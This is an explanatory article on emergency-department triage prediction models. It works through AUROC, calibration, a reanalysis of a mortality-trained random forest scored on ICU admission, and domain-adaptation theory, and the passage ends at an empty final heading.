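# When a model trained on one outcome is scored on another: prediction failures in hospital triage

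## Emergency triage, prediction targets and how a ranking is scored

A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient into a number, usually read as the probability of some outcome. In emergency departments, that outcome is most often admission to hospital, transfer to intensive care or death, and the number is meant to help staff decide who needs attention first. Researchers build the model by fitting it to past visits with known outcomes. The outcome they fit it to is the training target, and the outcome later used to check its predictions is the evaluation target. The two can differ. For example, a hospital might use a score built to predict death to plan intensive-care beds. A model that predicts its training target well can still predict the evaluation target badly. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a model fitted to deaths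 that ranked emergency patients little better than chance on average across two outcomes.

### From the front door to a bed

Much triage research uses data from a single emergency department, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) is a public database of about 425,000 visits to that department from 2011 to 2019, with names removed and dates shifted.

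A hypothetical 70-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department short of breath. The department records when and how she arrived. MIMIC's *The edstays table* lists 251,849 walk-ins and 155,752 ambulance arrivals. A nurse measures her temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, asks her to rate her pain from 0 to 10, and writes down her chief complaint, which is her own reason for coming. The nurse then assigns her a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

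According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use this scale. The nurse makes four decisions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is a 1. A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is a 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take and assigns a 3 for two or more, a 4 for one, and a 5 for none. Blood tests and a chest X-ray count as two kinds, so the breathless woman starts as a 3. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If the woman's heart rate is 112, the nurse may well move her up to 2.

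The scale therefore mixes two quantities. Levels 1 and 2 indicate how much danger the patient is in, while levels 3 to 5 mostly predict how much work their care will take. Nurses also apply the scale unevenly. The handbook cites studies in which they assigned the right level 59% of the time.

While she is in the department, staff repeat her vital signs and list the medicines she takes at home, and an automatic cabinet logs most of the drugs they give her. Johnson and colleagues warn that the record does not clearly document many interventions, including major ones such as putting in a breathing tube. Professional coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, for billing. Yet Ramadan (2025) found that 40.2% of the studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of a hospital stay gave the model codes from that same stay. In Ramadan's own test models for predicting death in hospital, the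 most important codes included "brain death" and "cardiac arrest".

A doctor then decides where she goes. Sadhuka and colleagues count 425,087 visits, of which 182,803 led to an ordinary ward, 20,213 led straight to intensive care, and 222,071 led to no hospital stay. Of the ward patients, 8,368 later moved to intensive care. The department's own field for how a visit ended records only 158,010 admissions. The gap probably comes from how admission is defined, since Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Emergency Department Triage Prediction Models with Machine Learning*, count any visit with a matching inpatient record and also find that about 47% of visits led to admission.

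If the woman is admitted to a ward, her record goes on to include laboratory results, treatments and whether she left the hospital alive. If she goes home, her record mostly stops, with no value for death in hospital, no test results from the following days and no diagnosis from a ward team. Even perfect record-keeping could not show what would have happened if she had been admitted. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as admission.

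Death at home is a partial exception. Since version 3.0, released in July 2024, the wider hospital database, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), has included dates of death for up to a year after discharge from the hospital or the emergency department. According to MIMIC's notes on its patient table, the dates come from hospital records and the Massachusetts death registry, so a death in another state could still be missing. A study whose target is death in hospital still leaves out these later deaths.

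### What triage models predict

Admission is a popular training target because beds are scarce and nearly every visit has a record of whether the patient was admitted. *Validating Emergency Department Admission Predictions Based on Local Data Through MIMIC-IV* (2025) is a recent example. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (2019), Raita, Goto and colleagues used data on 135,470 adult visits from a US national survey to model both admission and "critical care", meaning direct admission to intensive care or death in hospital.

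Xie and colleagues defined three prediction targets on the Boston data so that other researchers could compare methods on equal terms. Admission followed 47.3% of visits. A critical outcome, defined as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, followed 5.9%. A return to the emergency department within 72 hours, which hospitals track as a sign that staff may have missed something on the first visit, followed 3.5%. Death in hospital alone, the target of the model mentioned at the start, followed 0.9%.

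None of these outcomes is the same as how sick the patient was on arrival. According to the nurses' handbook, some level-1 patients go home the same day, for instance after treatment for low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) considered checking triage decisions against admission, intensive care and death, but decided against using this as a main measure. A patient the nurse rightly calls urgent may avoid intensive care and death because treatment came in time, and local admission habits also affect the outcomes.

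### Computing an AUROC by hand

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged against the share of patients without it who are flagged, as the alarm threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that patients without the outcome tend to score higher than those with it.

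Here are five invented patients, all of them admitted, with a model's predicted risk of death.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | Died | Went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | yes | no |
| B | 0.25 | no | yes |
| C | 0.10 | yes | no |
| D | 0.05 | no | yes |
| E | 0.02 | no | no |

Patients A and C died and the other three survived, which makes six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A scores above B, D and E, so all three of A's pairs are in the right order. C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC for death is 0.83.

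The same model's scores for the same patients can also be evaluated against intensive care. B ranks above C and E but below A, and D ranks above only E. That makes three of the six pairs correct, or 0.50.

The pattern in the table is plausible. The counts in Xie and colleagues imply that 1,538 of the 3,950 patients who died in hospital were not transferred to intensive care within 12 hours, and that about nine in ten of those who were transferred within that time left hospital alive.

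Their data also allow the same exercise with a real ranking, the nurse's ESI level. Its AUROC is 0.804 for critical outcomes and 0.711 for admission. They don't report an AUROC for 72-hour returns, but the number of returning patients at each level gives a value of about 0.44, which means that patients whom nurses considered *less* urgent were somewhat more likely to come back. Part of this is probably an artefact, because the count includes visits that ended in admission, and patients can't return while they are still in hospital.

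Returns are also hard to predict, even for a model fitted to them. Xie and colleagues fitted gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to each outcome separately. It reached 0.881 for critical outcomes and 0.820 for admission, but only 0.699 for returns, even with extra information from the visit. A score developed for one outcome that does poorly on another should therefore be compared with a model fitted to the new outcome, not with its own performance on the original one.

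### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

The AUROC depends only on the order of patients' predicted risks. If every risk in the table above were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a patient whose stated risk was 40% would now have a stated risk of 20%. Calibration is a separate property that describes whether the probabilities are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome.

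A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is ideally zero. It is calculated by sorting patients into groups with similar predictions, taking the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 20% risk of death and 100 patients a 60% risk. Nine of the 900 (1%) and ten of the 100 (10%) die. The gaps between predicted and observed risk are 0.19 and 0.50, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.22. The predicted risks are far too high, but the ranking is still useful because patients in the second group die ten times as often, and the AUROC is 0.72. Changing the two predictions to 1% and 10% would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC unchanged.

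Conversely, a model can be perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding who goes first. Nineteen of the thousand patients died, so a model that assigns everyone a risk of 1.9% has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

When the prediction target changes, errors in ranking and errors in the predicted risks need different fixes. If a mortality score ranks patients correctly for intensive care but its predicted risks are too low, rescaling them on a modest sample of recorded intensive-care admissions will fix the problem. Rescaling that keeps patients in the same order can't raise the AUROC of a score that ranks them no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

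### What can change between training and use

Here x stands for the inputs, such as vital signs and chief complaint, and y stands for the outcome. Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" to mean any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and they distinguish several kinds.

- **Covariate shift** means different patients. The mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but patients with the same inputs keep the same risk.
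- **Label shift** is a different frequency of the outcome. P(y) changes, while the patients who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do those who do not.
- **Concept shift** is a different relation between inputs and outcome: P(y | x) changes, so the same vital signs now carry another risk.
- **A change of target** replaces y with another outcome altogether.

Real datasets often differ both in their mix of patients and in how often patients at the same triage level are hospitalised. In the national survey that Raita and colleagues used, 16.2% of adult visits ended in hospitalisation, against 47.3% in Boston. Part of this gap reflects the mix of patients, since Boston's nurses put 39% of visits in the two most urgent levels, compared with 14% nationally. But if Boston had hospitalised patients at the national rate for each ESI level, its overall rate would have been only about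 25%. The rest of the gap comes from higher rates within levels. At level 2, for example, 69% of patients were hospitalised in Boston and 36% in the national test data. Boston's doctors may admit more readily, or its level-2 patients may be sicker in ways that the level does not capture. These figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The outcome throughout that comparison was still hospitalisation, apart from minor differences in definition. The subject here is a change of outcome, which often comes with a change of patients. For example, a model of death in hospital can only be trained on admitted patients. Using it on arrival at the emergency department to predict intensive care changes the outcome and also adds the patients who would have gone home. "Out-of-distribution" can refer to either change or both, so each use should specify which is meant. "In-distribution" means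 predicting the training outcome in new patients from the same population as the training data.

Under pure label shift, the AUROC stays the same and only the probabilities need correcting. Under pure covariate shift, a model with the right probability for every combination of inputs remains right, although its AUROC may change because the new patients are easier or harder to tell apart. A change of target guarantees neither. Even a model that gave each patient's exact probability of death would rank patients well for intensive care only to the extent that a higher probability of death goes with a higher probability of intensive care.

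## A mortality model scored on other outcomes in the emergency department

Sadhuka and colleagues measured how well a death score ranks patients for intensive care, but only as a preliminary check. They mainly wanted to know whether doctors admit women and men at the same estimated risk of dying, and they built a new statistical model to find out. Before relying on it, they compared it with four simpler models on the Boston visits. One of these was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on deaths, and its AUROC, averaged over two evaluation targets, was 0.535 for women and 0.527 for men.

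They posted the paper in November 2025, and it appeared the next year in the proceedings of the Machine Learning for Health Symposium. The forest was a side issue in the paper, and they explain its result in one sentence. The reported numbers fit more than one explanation of what went wrong.

### Inputs and evaluation targets

Women made 229,898 of the 425,087 visits and men made 195,189. The models' inputs included seven triage measurements, which were six vital-sign readings and the pain score. Sadhuka and colleagues also included the square of each standardised measurement, because a very low heart rate can be as worrying as a very high one. Age and ten yes-or-no indicators for common chief complaints bring the total to 25 inputs. Where a measurement was missing or impossible, they filled in the average. They left out the nurse's ESI level because they wanted to compare it with their model's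 risk estimates afterwards.

This is little information to predict from. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the benchmark described earlier, lists the same ten complaints, which by its counts cover at most 39% of visits. Sadhuka and colleagues also treat age as something the hospital learns only on admission, although MIMIC's patient table has an age for everyone. In Xie and colleagues' random forests, age was the most important input for all three outcomes. Sadhuka and colleagues don't explain what age the simpler models used for people who went home.

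The first evaluation target was death in hospital, scored only on admitted patients, about 2% of whom died. The second was admission to intensive care, which followed 5.7% of women's visits and 8.0% of men's. Sadhuka and colleagues calculated AUROC and ECE for each target and reported the average of each metric across the two targets.

### The models and their scores

They trained the random forest on death among patients with a recorded outcome. The other three simple models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. They trained one on death, again using only patients with a recorded outcome, and another on intensive-care admission, which is known for every visit. They trained the third on death across all visits, counting everyone who went home as a survivor. Their own model, which they call a funnel model, fits the admission decisions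 and the deaths together.

| Model | Training target | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | ECE, women | ECE, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Death, where recorded | 0.535 | 0.527 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Logistic regression | Death, where recorded | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression | Intensive-care admission | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.276 | 0.331 |
| Logistic regression | Death, with patients sent home counted as survivors | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
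| Funnel model | Admission decisions and death together | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

None of these AUROCs is high. Xie and colleagues reached 0.864 with a logistic regression for critical outcomes at the same hospital, using 64 inputs that included patients' earlier illnesses. The comparison is rough because their figure is for a single outcome rather than an average of two, but it suggests that limited inputs lowered every model's AUROC here.

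Sadhuka and colleagues explain the forest's results by saying that it "performs well in-distribution" but fails on the "out-of-distribution (censored y and ICU admission) tasks". Here y stands for death in hospital.

### Splitting the average

The AUROCs for death and intensive care average 0.535, so they add up to 1.07. For men, they add up to 1.054. If we assume a value for death, we can therefore calculate the value for intensive care. The same calculation works for the regression trained on death.

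| Assumed AUROC for death | Forest on intensive care (women / men) | Regression on intensive care (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.54 |

If the forest did well on death among admitted patients, it must have ranked patients for intensive care worse than chance. At 0.75 for death, a woman who went to intensive care would have a lower score than a woman who did not in about two-thirds of pairs. A hospital could then reverse the forest's ranking to get a usable intensive-care score. That would be odd, because the two outcomes overlap heavily. The rates that Sadhuka and colleagues report imply that more than three-quarters of the recorded deaths were among patients who had been in intensive care. About 13% of those patients died, compared with about 0.5% of patients on the wards.

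Alternatively, the forest may have been poor at both tasks, with AUROCs of perhaps 0.56 and 0.51. In that case there was no reversal, and "performs well" can't refer to predicting death among admitted patients in general.

Separate figures for each outcome would settle this. Sadhuka and colleagues write that their appendix shows the funnel model predicting both outcomes well. The appendix to the November 2025 paper has plots comparing predicted and actual rates of admission and death, and results by race, but it doesn't give a separate AUROC for either outcome for the funnel model or the forest. The team says its released code consists of the funnel model and the scripts that prepare the data. A researcher with access to MIMIC could use those scripts to train a new forest, but would have to guess the settings because the paper doesn't give the original ones.

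Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026), in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, trained several models to predict death in hospital, using a sample of 10,000 patients from the same database. Given inputs like the Boston forest's (vital signs plus indicators of consciousness and oxygen support), a random forest reached an AUROC of 0.755 and a logistic regression 0.704. At first sight, this supports the idea that the Boston forest was good at predicting the outcome it was trained on.

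Other results in the same study point the other way. When Solaiman and colleagues removed any one of the five vital signs, the forest's AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.58. Removing heart rate alone is unlikely to have caused a drop of 0.17, especially as a forest given only breathing rate scored 0.599. These runs probably also left out the indicators of consciousness and oxygen support, which were among the study's most influential inputs and which Sadhuka and colleagues did not use. If so, a forest with only routine vital signs scores a little under 0.6 for death. The patients were also unusually sick (12% died and 45% went to intensive care within a day), which makes it harder to tell survivors from those who died. If the AUROC for death were 0.57, the women's figure for intensive care would be exactly 0.50.

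### The regression trained on death

Like the forest, the regression was trained on death but scored on other outcomes too. Its average AUROC was 0.12 higher for both sexes, which makes the sum above about 0.25 higher for women. If the two models predicted death equally well, the forest's AUROC for intensive care was therefore about 0.25 lower for women.

So moving from death to intensive care can't by itself explain an average near chance. The regression trained on death averaged only 0.016 below the one trained on intensive care for women, and 0.026 below for men. If the two outcomes ranked patients in unrelated ways, these gaps would have been larger. The averages may still hide larger gaps on the separate tasks, because a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other. Sadhuka and colleagues report that models trained on death tended to predict death better and intensive care worse.

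Forests do not generally fail on this hospital's data either. Xie and colleagues, using 64 inputs, found that a forest slightly outperformed logistic regression for critical outcomes (0.875 against 0.864) and for admission (0.819 against 0.806). About 94% of their critical outcomes involved a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, so the first comparison almost entirely tests intensive-care prediction. The forest did slightly worse than the regression on returns within 72 hours, a rarer outcome (0.666 against 0.683). Deaths are rarer still, so a forest trained on them with weak inputs might trail a regression a little, but a deficit of 0.12 is seven times as large as the one for returns.

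### Which patients supplied the training labels

Sadhuka and colleagues are inconsistent about which patients' deaths they trained on. They write that death is known for patients discharged from either the wards or intensive care, and that the regression used only patients with a known outcome, which would mean all admitted patients. But when they explain the forest's result, they call its training target "y in ICU".

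The two readings imply very different training sets. Only about 28,600 of the roughly 203,000 admissions included intensive care. A forest trained on that smaller group would have learned which of the sickest patients died, with no data on ordinary ward patients or anyone who went home.

On this second reading, the forest's in-distribution task is death among intensive-care patients, which is not one of the two reported tasks. Both reported tasks would be out-of-distribution. Death among all admitted patients would be the same outcome in a wider population, and intensive-care admission would be a different outcome in a much wider one. The forest could have done well on deaths in intensive care and still scored about 0.53 on each reported task, with no reversed ranking. "Censored y" would also make sense as a name for the ward deaths that the forest did not see in training.

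It may just be loose wording. If the forest did learn from all admitted patients, its reported AUROC for death is in-distribution and the earlier arithmetic applies in full, so either it did poorly on its own training target or it tended to rank patients who needed intensive care below those who did not. The comparison with the regression also depends on which patients the forest learned from. If both models were trained on the same patients, the main difference between them is the method, but if only the forest was limited to intensive-care patients, that restriction could explain much of the gap.

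### What the funnel model gained

The funnel model has the highest average AUROC for both sexes, but it leads the regression trained on intensive care by only 0.003 for women and 0.009 for men. Sadhuka and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. Their rates imply about 2,200 deaths among women. With that many deaths, an AUROC for death has a standard error of roughly 0.006 even if it is calculated from every visit, so a lead of 0.003 in the average is weak evidence that the funnel model is better for women.

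The design of the comparison also gave the funnel model an advantage. The model produces one probability for intensive care and another for death, and each is scored on its own task, while each simpler model produces a single score for both tasks. A hospital that wanted to predict two outcomes with logistic regression would fit two regressions, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

The published averages show how well such a pair would have to perform to beat the funnel model. The regression trained on intensive care has an average AUROC of 0.674 for women. Replacing its AUROC for death with that of the regression trained on death would change the average by half the difference between the two. The pair would therefore beat the funnel model's 0.677 if the regression trained on death had an AUROC for death more than 0.006 higher. For men, the difference would need to be more than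 0.018. Both seem quite possible, given the trade-off that Sadhuka and colleagues describe.

All the simpler models are calibrated worse than a rule that gives every patient a risk of zero. The ECE of that rule is the frequency of the outcome, which averages about 0.04 across the two tasks for women and 0.05 for men. The best of the simpler models has an ECE of 0.145 for women and 0.108 for men, so the funnel model's lead looks large when its own ECE is 0.011 for women and 0.014 for men.

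Errors this large mean that the models overestimated risk on average. The ECE cannot exceed the average predicted risk plus the average frequency of the outcome. For the forest in women, the ECE was 0.285 and the outcomes occur about 4% of the time, so the average predicted risk was at least 24%. The same calculation gives at least 43% for the regression in which patients sent home were counted as survivors.

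Ordinary logistic regression would not produce predictions this high, because its fitting procedure makes the average prediction equal to the frequency of the outcome in the training data, which was about 1% for this last regression. Something else must have raised the predictions. A common cause is class weighting, where the researcher counts each death as much as many survivors so that the rare deaths have more influence on the fit. Sadhuka and colleagues don't mention using it, so this is a guess. If it is right, much of the calibration gap comes from a training setting rather than from hidden outcomes, and rescaling the predictions would remove most of it.

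Part of the calibration error was also unavoidable with a single score. If a woman has a true 2% risk of death and a true 10% risk of intensive care, one number cannot be correct for both.

### Deaths among patients sent home

Sadhuka and colleagues list "censored y" among the tasks on which the forest failed. If the term means deaths among people the department sent home, the Boston results can't support that claim. Sadhuka and colleagues state that they scored death only for hospitalised patients, so patients sent home count towards the intensive-care half of the 0.535 but not the death half.

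Some of the missing deaths are in the database. MIMIC's visit table lists 377 visits that ended with the patient dying in the department, but a design that treats death as unknown for anyone who never reached a ward would leave out those without an inpatient record. The dates of death that Johnson and colleagues added in version 3.0 would extend the check to deaths at home. Sadhuka and colleagues seem to have used an earlier release, because they describe data ending in 2019 and version 3.0 added stays from 2020 to 2022. *The Scoring Model to Predict ICU Stay and Mortality After Emergency Admissions* used MIMIC to count deaths within 7 and 30 days among 30,366 patients with the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, including deaths after discharge from the emergency department. The same approach could test the forest on patients who went home, although death within 30 days is not quite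 the same outcome as death before leaving hospital.

Sadhuka and colleagues did score models on hidden deaths in a simulation, where they could generate an outcome for every patient. Each artificial patient had six random characteristics, three visible at the first stage and three only after admission. A logistic formula turned these into an average risk, and the simulated doctor's estimate varied randomly around it. Patients whose estimated risk exceeded one threshold entered hospital, and those above a higher threshold went on to intensive care. The researchers then hid some patients' outcomes, trained each model on the rest and scored it on the hidden ones. They again give inconsistent descriptions, saying in one passage that they hid the outcome of everyone who did not reach intensive care, and in another that they hid only the outcomes of those sent home at the first stage.

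| Model | Training target | AUROC for hidden deaths | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Death, where recorded | 0.625 | 0.347 |
| Logistic regression | Death, where recorded | 0.722 | 0.302 |
| Logistic regression | Intensive-care admission | 0.743 | 0.155 |
| Logistic regression | Death, with hidden outcomes counted as survival | 0.739 | 0.166 |
| Funnel model | Admission decisions and death together | 0.786 | 0.040 |

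The funnel model's AUROC is 0.043 higher than the next best here, a much clearer lead than in the Boston data. But the researchers generated the patients using the funnel model's own assumptions, including that doctors admit every patient whose estimated risk is above a fixed threshold. Real doctors also consider whether a bed is free, whether someone is at home to help and what the patient wants. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the Boston results suggest that its advantage in ranking may be small when they hold only roughly.

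The regression trained on intensive care admission, without any data on deaths, ranked the hidden deaths better than the regression trained on death. It could use data from every patient, and in this artificial hospital the risk of death alone determined who went to intensive care. Its estimates of each characteristic's weight were poor, with an average error of 1.33 compared with 0.21 for the regression trained on death. This had little effect on its ranking, because making all the weights too large or too small by the same factor leaves patients in the same order.

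In the simulation, the forest came last again, 0.097 behind the regression trained on death, compared with about 0.12 in the Boston data. The simulated gap appeared even though both models were trained and scored on the same outcome and only the patients differed. Some of it comes from the set-up, because the simulated risks follow a logistic formula that a logistic regression can match exactly and a forest can only approximate.

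## When a ranking learned for one outcome carries over to another

Suppose a model is trained to predict one outcome, A, and scored on another, B. In Boston, A was death in hospital and B was admission to intensive care. A model that gives every patient's exact probability of A can still fail on B, and how badly it fails depends on how the probabilities of A and B vary together across patients.

### The best possible ranking

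The best ranking for B sorts patients by P(B | X), the probability of B given their inputs. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, prove that no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. For any number of false alarms a department can tolerate, it catches the most cases of B by first flagging the patients with the highest probability of B. *Combining several screening tests* applies the same result to cancer screening, where the best way to combine several markers is to rank people by their probability of disease given all of them.

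Only the order matters, so any score that rises whenever P(B | X) rises is equally good for ranking patients by B. A perfect score for A is therefore also a perfect score for B if the two probabilities always rise together. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, studies this condition, including cases where the mix of patients changes too. One example is a human annotator who makes mistakes but is more likely to say "yes" when the true answer is more likely to be yes. Scott measures success by the share of true cases a model catches when it may flag only a fixed fraction of patients, which suits a hospital with few beds. If the condition holds, a model trained on A can reach the best possible value of this measure for B, given enough data and no new patients of a kind missing from training. The hospital needs the new patients' inputs to set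 the alarm threshold, but not their outcomes.

The condition is strict because any two patients with the same risk of death must also have the same chance of intensive care. Here are three invented, equal-sized groups of admitted patients that don't meet it.

| Group | Risk of death | Chance of intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 2% | 30% |
| Pneumonia with advanced cancer | 20% | 6% |
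| Skin infection | 1% | 3% |

Many of the cancer patients have decided against intensive care, while the asthma patients may need a ventilator for a day and then recover. A model that gives every patient's exact risk of death has an AUROC of 0.80 for death and 0.53 for intensive care. The best possible ranking of these groups for intensive care would reach 0.77.

The whole loss comes from placing the cancer patients above the asthma patients. Clémençon and colleagues give a formula for the loss from such mistakes. Each random pair of patients that the score puts in the wrong order contributes the difference between their chances of B, and every other pair contributes zero. The loss in AUROC is the average contribution divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall frequency of B. In the example, 2/9 of random pairs have one patient from each of the asthma and cancer groups, their chances differ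 by 0.24, and p is 0.13. The loss is 0.24 × 2/9 ÷ (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), or about 0.24. Swapping the cancer and skin-infection groups instead would lower the AUROC by only 0.03, because their chances of intensive care are close.

The formula also shows why an imperfect model can lose accuracy even when the two probabilities rise together. The model puts the same pairs of patients in the wrong order for both outcomes, but how much each pair lowers accuracy depends on the outcome. A death model that fails to separate two kinds of low-risk patient loses little accuracy when scored on death. If one kind often needs a day of intensive care and the other never does, the same error lowers accuracy much more when the model is scored on intensive care.

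### An angle between two scores

When the inputs are normally distributed, a single number describes how closely two rankings agree. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, both in patients with B and in patients without it. The groups differ only in their mean, which for patients with B is shifted a distance d along some direction u in the space of inputs. For example, u might combine a faster heart rate with lower oxygen saturation.

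A linear score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it also measures patients along a direction w. Let w and u have length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. We can then derive the AUROC in three steps.

1. Among patients without B, the score has a normal distribution with variance 1 and some mean m. Among patients with B, the variance is also 1 but the mean is m + d cos θ, because only the part of the shift that lies along w affects the score.
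2. Take one random patient from each group and subtract the score of the patient without B from the score of the patient with B. The difference has a normal distribution with mean d cos θ and variance 2.
3. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d cos θ / √2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024) derive a more general formula that allows inputs with any variances and correlations. The formula above is its simplest case.

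If d is 1.466, the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.85. Other directions do worse.

| cos θ | Angle | AUROC for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.54 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 107° | 0.38 |

The cosine is also the correlation between the two scores among patients who share the same outcome for B. This holds even when the inputs are correlated, as long as those correlations are the same in patients with and without B. A death score that correlates at 0.5 with the best intensive-care score would therefore have an AUROC of 0.70, which is well below the best score's 0.85 but still useful. An AUROC of 0.535, the Boston forest's average for women, would imply a correlation below 0.1 if it came from a single outcome.

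We should expect an AUROC near 0.5 when two outcomes are unrelated. With 25 inputs, the number used in Boston, a direction chosen at random has a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2 with an outcome's best score about two-thirds of the time, which would give an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58. Death and intensive care are clearly related, so an angle close to 90° between their best scores would be surprising.

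When the angle exceeds 90°, reversing the score raises the AUROC, so 0.38 becomes 0.62. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* advises clinicians to treat an AUROC below 0.5 as a sign that someone set the test's direction wrongly. It cites a comparison of heart-tracing algorithms in which five of eleven AUROCs were below 0.5. The advice is good for a single marker, because low values can simply mean disease. Reversing a death score is riskier, because the hospital would give priority to the patients least likely to die. It would first need recorded intensive-care admissions to know that the ranking was backwards for that outcome.

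### An AUROC of 0.5 can hide information

Under the angle formula, a score at 90° can't predict B by itself. This assumes that patients with and without B differ only in their averages. Suppose both groups have an average heart rate of 85, but the standard deviation is 15 beats per minute in patients who don't need intensive care and 30 in those who do. The second group includes many patients with dangerously fast or slow heart rates. Ranking patients by heart rate gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the fast cases rank high as often as the slow cases rank low. Ranking them by how far their heart rate is from 85 gives 0.70.

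In Sadhuka and colleagues' funnel model, a lower diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) generally meant a higher risk of death, but very high values raised the risk too. The model could capture both patterns because it included squared measurements. A straight-line score can capture only the first.

Bianco and colleagues show that when two normally distributed groups have the same averages, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. If the groups differ in spread, they recommend a quadratic score, which can use that difference. Their data come from 270 breast cancer patients whose treatment can damage the heart. Over most of the heartbeat, ultrasound curves of heart movement had similar averages in patients with and without heart damage, but the curves of patients with damage were bunched more closely together.

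A score that is uninformative alone can also be useful in combination with another. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) uses a formula by the statisticians Su and Liu for the AUROC of the best linear combination of normally distributed markers. If one marker has an AUROC of 0.70, another has 0.50, and their correlation within each group is 0.8, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.81 for the best combination. The second marker doesn't separate the groups, but it tracks much of the noise in the first, so subtracting it removes that noise.

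A death score with an AUROC of 0.5 for intensive care may therefore still be worth keeping as an input to a new model. Plotting the frequency of intensive care against the score would show a U-shape that can't be seen from the AUROC. Neither the new model nor the plot changes the original ranking, so a hospital that used that ranking to decide who goes first would still do no better than chance.

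### A bound that depends on the outcomes agreeing

Computer scientists usually study the transfer of a model from one setting to another under the name "domain adaptation". The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that answer yes or no, and it measures how often they are wrong. Apart from a term for sampling error, it states that

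error on B in the new patients ≤ error on A in the training patients + D/2 + λ

D measures how different the two groups of patients look. Any two classifiers of the kind under study, such as two linear rules, disagree on some share of patients in the training group and some share in the new group. D/2 is the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of such classifiers. Calculating D requires only the patients' inputs, because it depends on whether the classifiers agree with each other, not on whether they are right.

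The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors on A and B that a single classifier could achieve if it were chosen with full knowledge of both outcomes. If death and intensive care require similar decisions, one classifier can do well on both and λ is small.

When only the outcome changes and the patients stay the same, D is zero. Let h be the trained classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about B, either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong about B. Whenever h disagrees with h*, at least one of them is wrong about A. The error of h on B is therefore at most its error on A plus the errors of h* on A and B, which sum to λ.

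The definition of λ also gives a lower bound on the error of h on B. No classifier of this kind has a combined error below λ, so the error of h on B is at least λ minus its error on A. If h is wrong about A for 2% of patients and λ is 0.15, its error on B must be between 13% and 17%. The lower the model's error on A, the more closely λ alone determines its error on B. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) states that with a large λ, "we cannot hope for a successful domain adaptation". Many of the methods it discusses try to reduce the differences between the model's representations of the two groups of patients, but there are no such differences to reduce when the patients are the same.

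A small λ is much less reassuring when outcomes are rare. In Boston, a rule that flags nobody is wrong about death in hospital for 0.9% of visits and about intensive care for roughly 7%, so λ is below 0.08 whether or not the outcomes are related. A death score could still have an AUROC of 0.5 for intensive care in the same data. The bound limits how many yes-or-no answers a classifier gets wrong, which for rare outcomes does little to constrain how well a score ranks patients.

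### Why unlabelled patients cannot reveal the joint error

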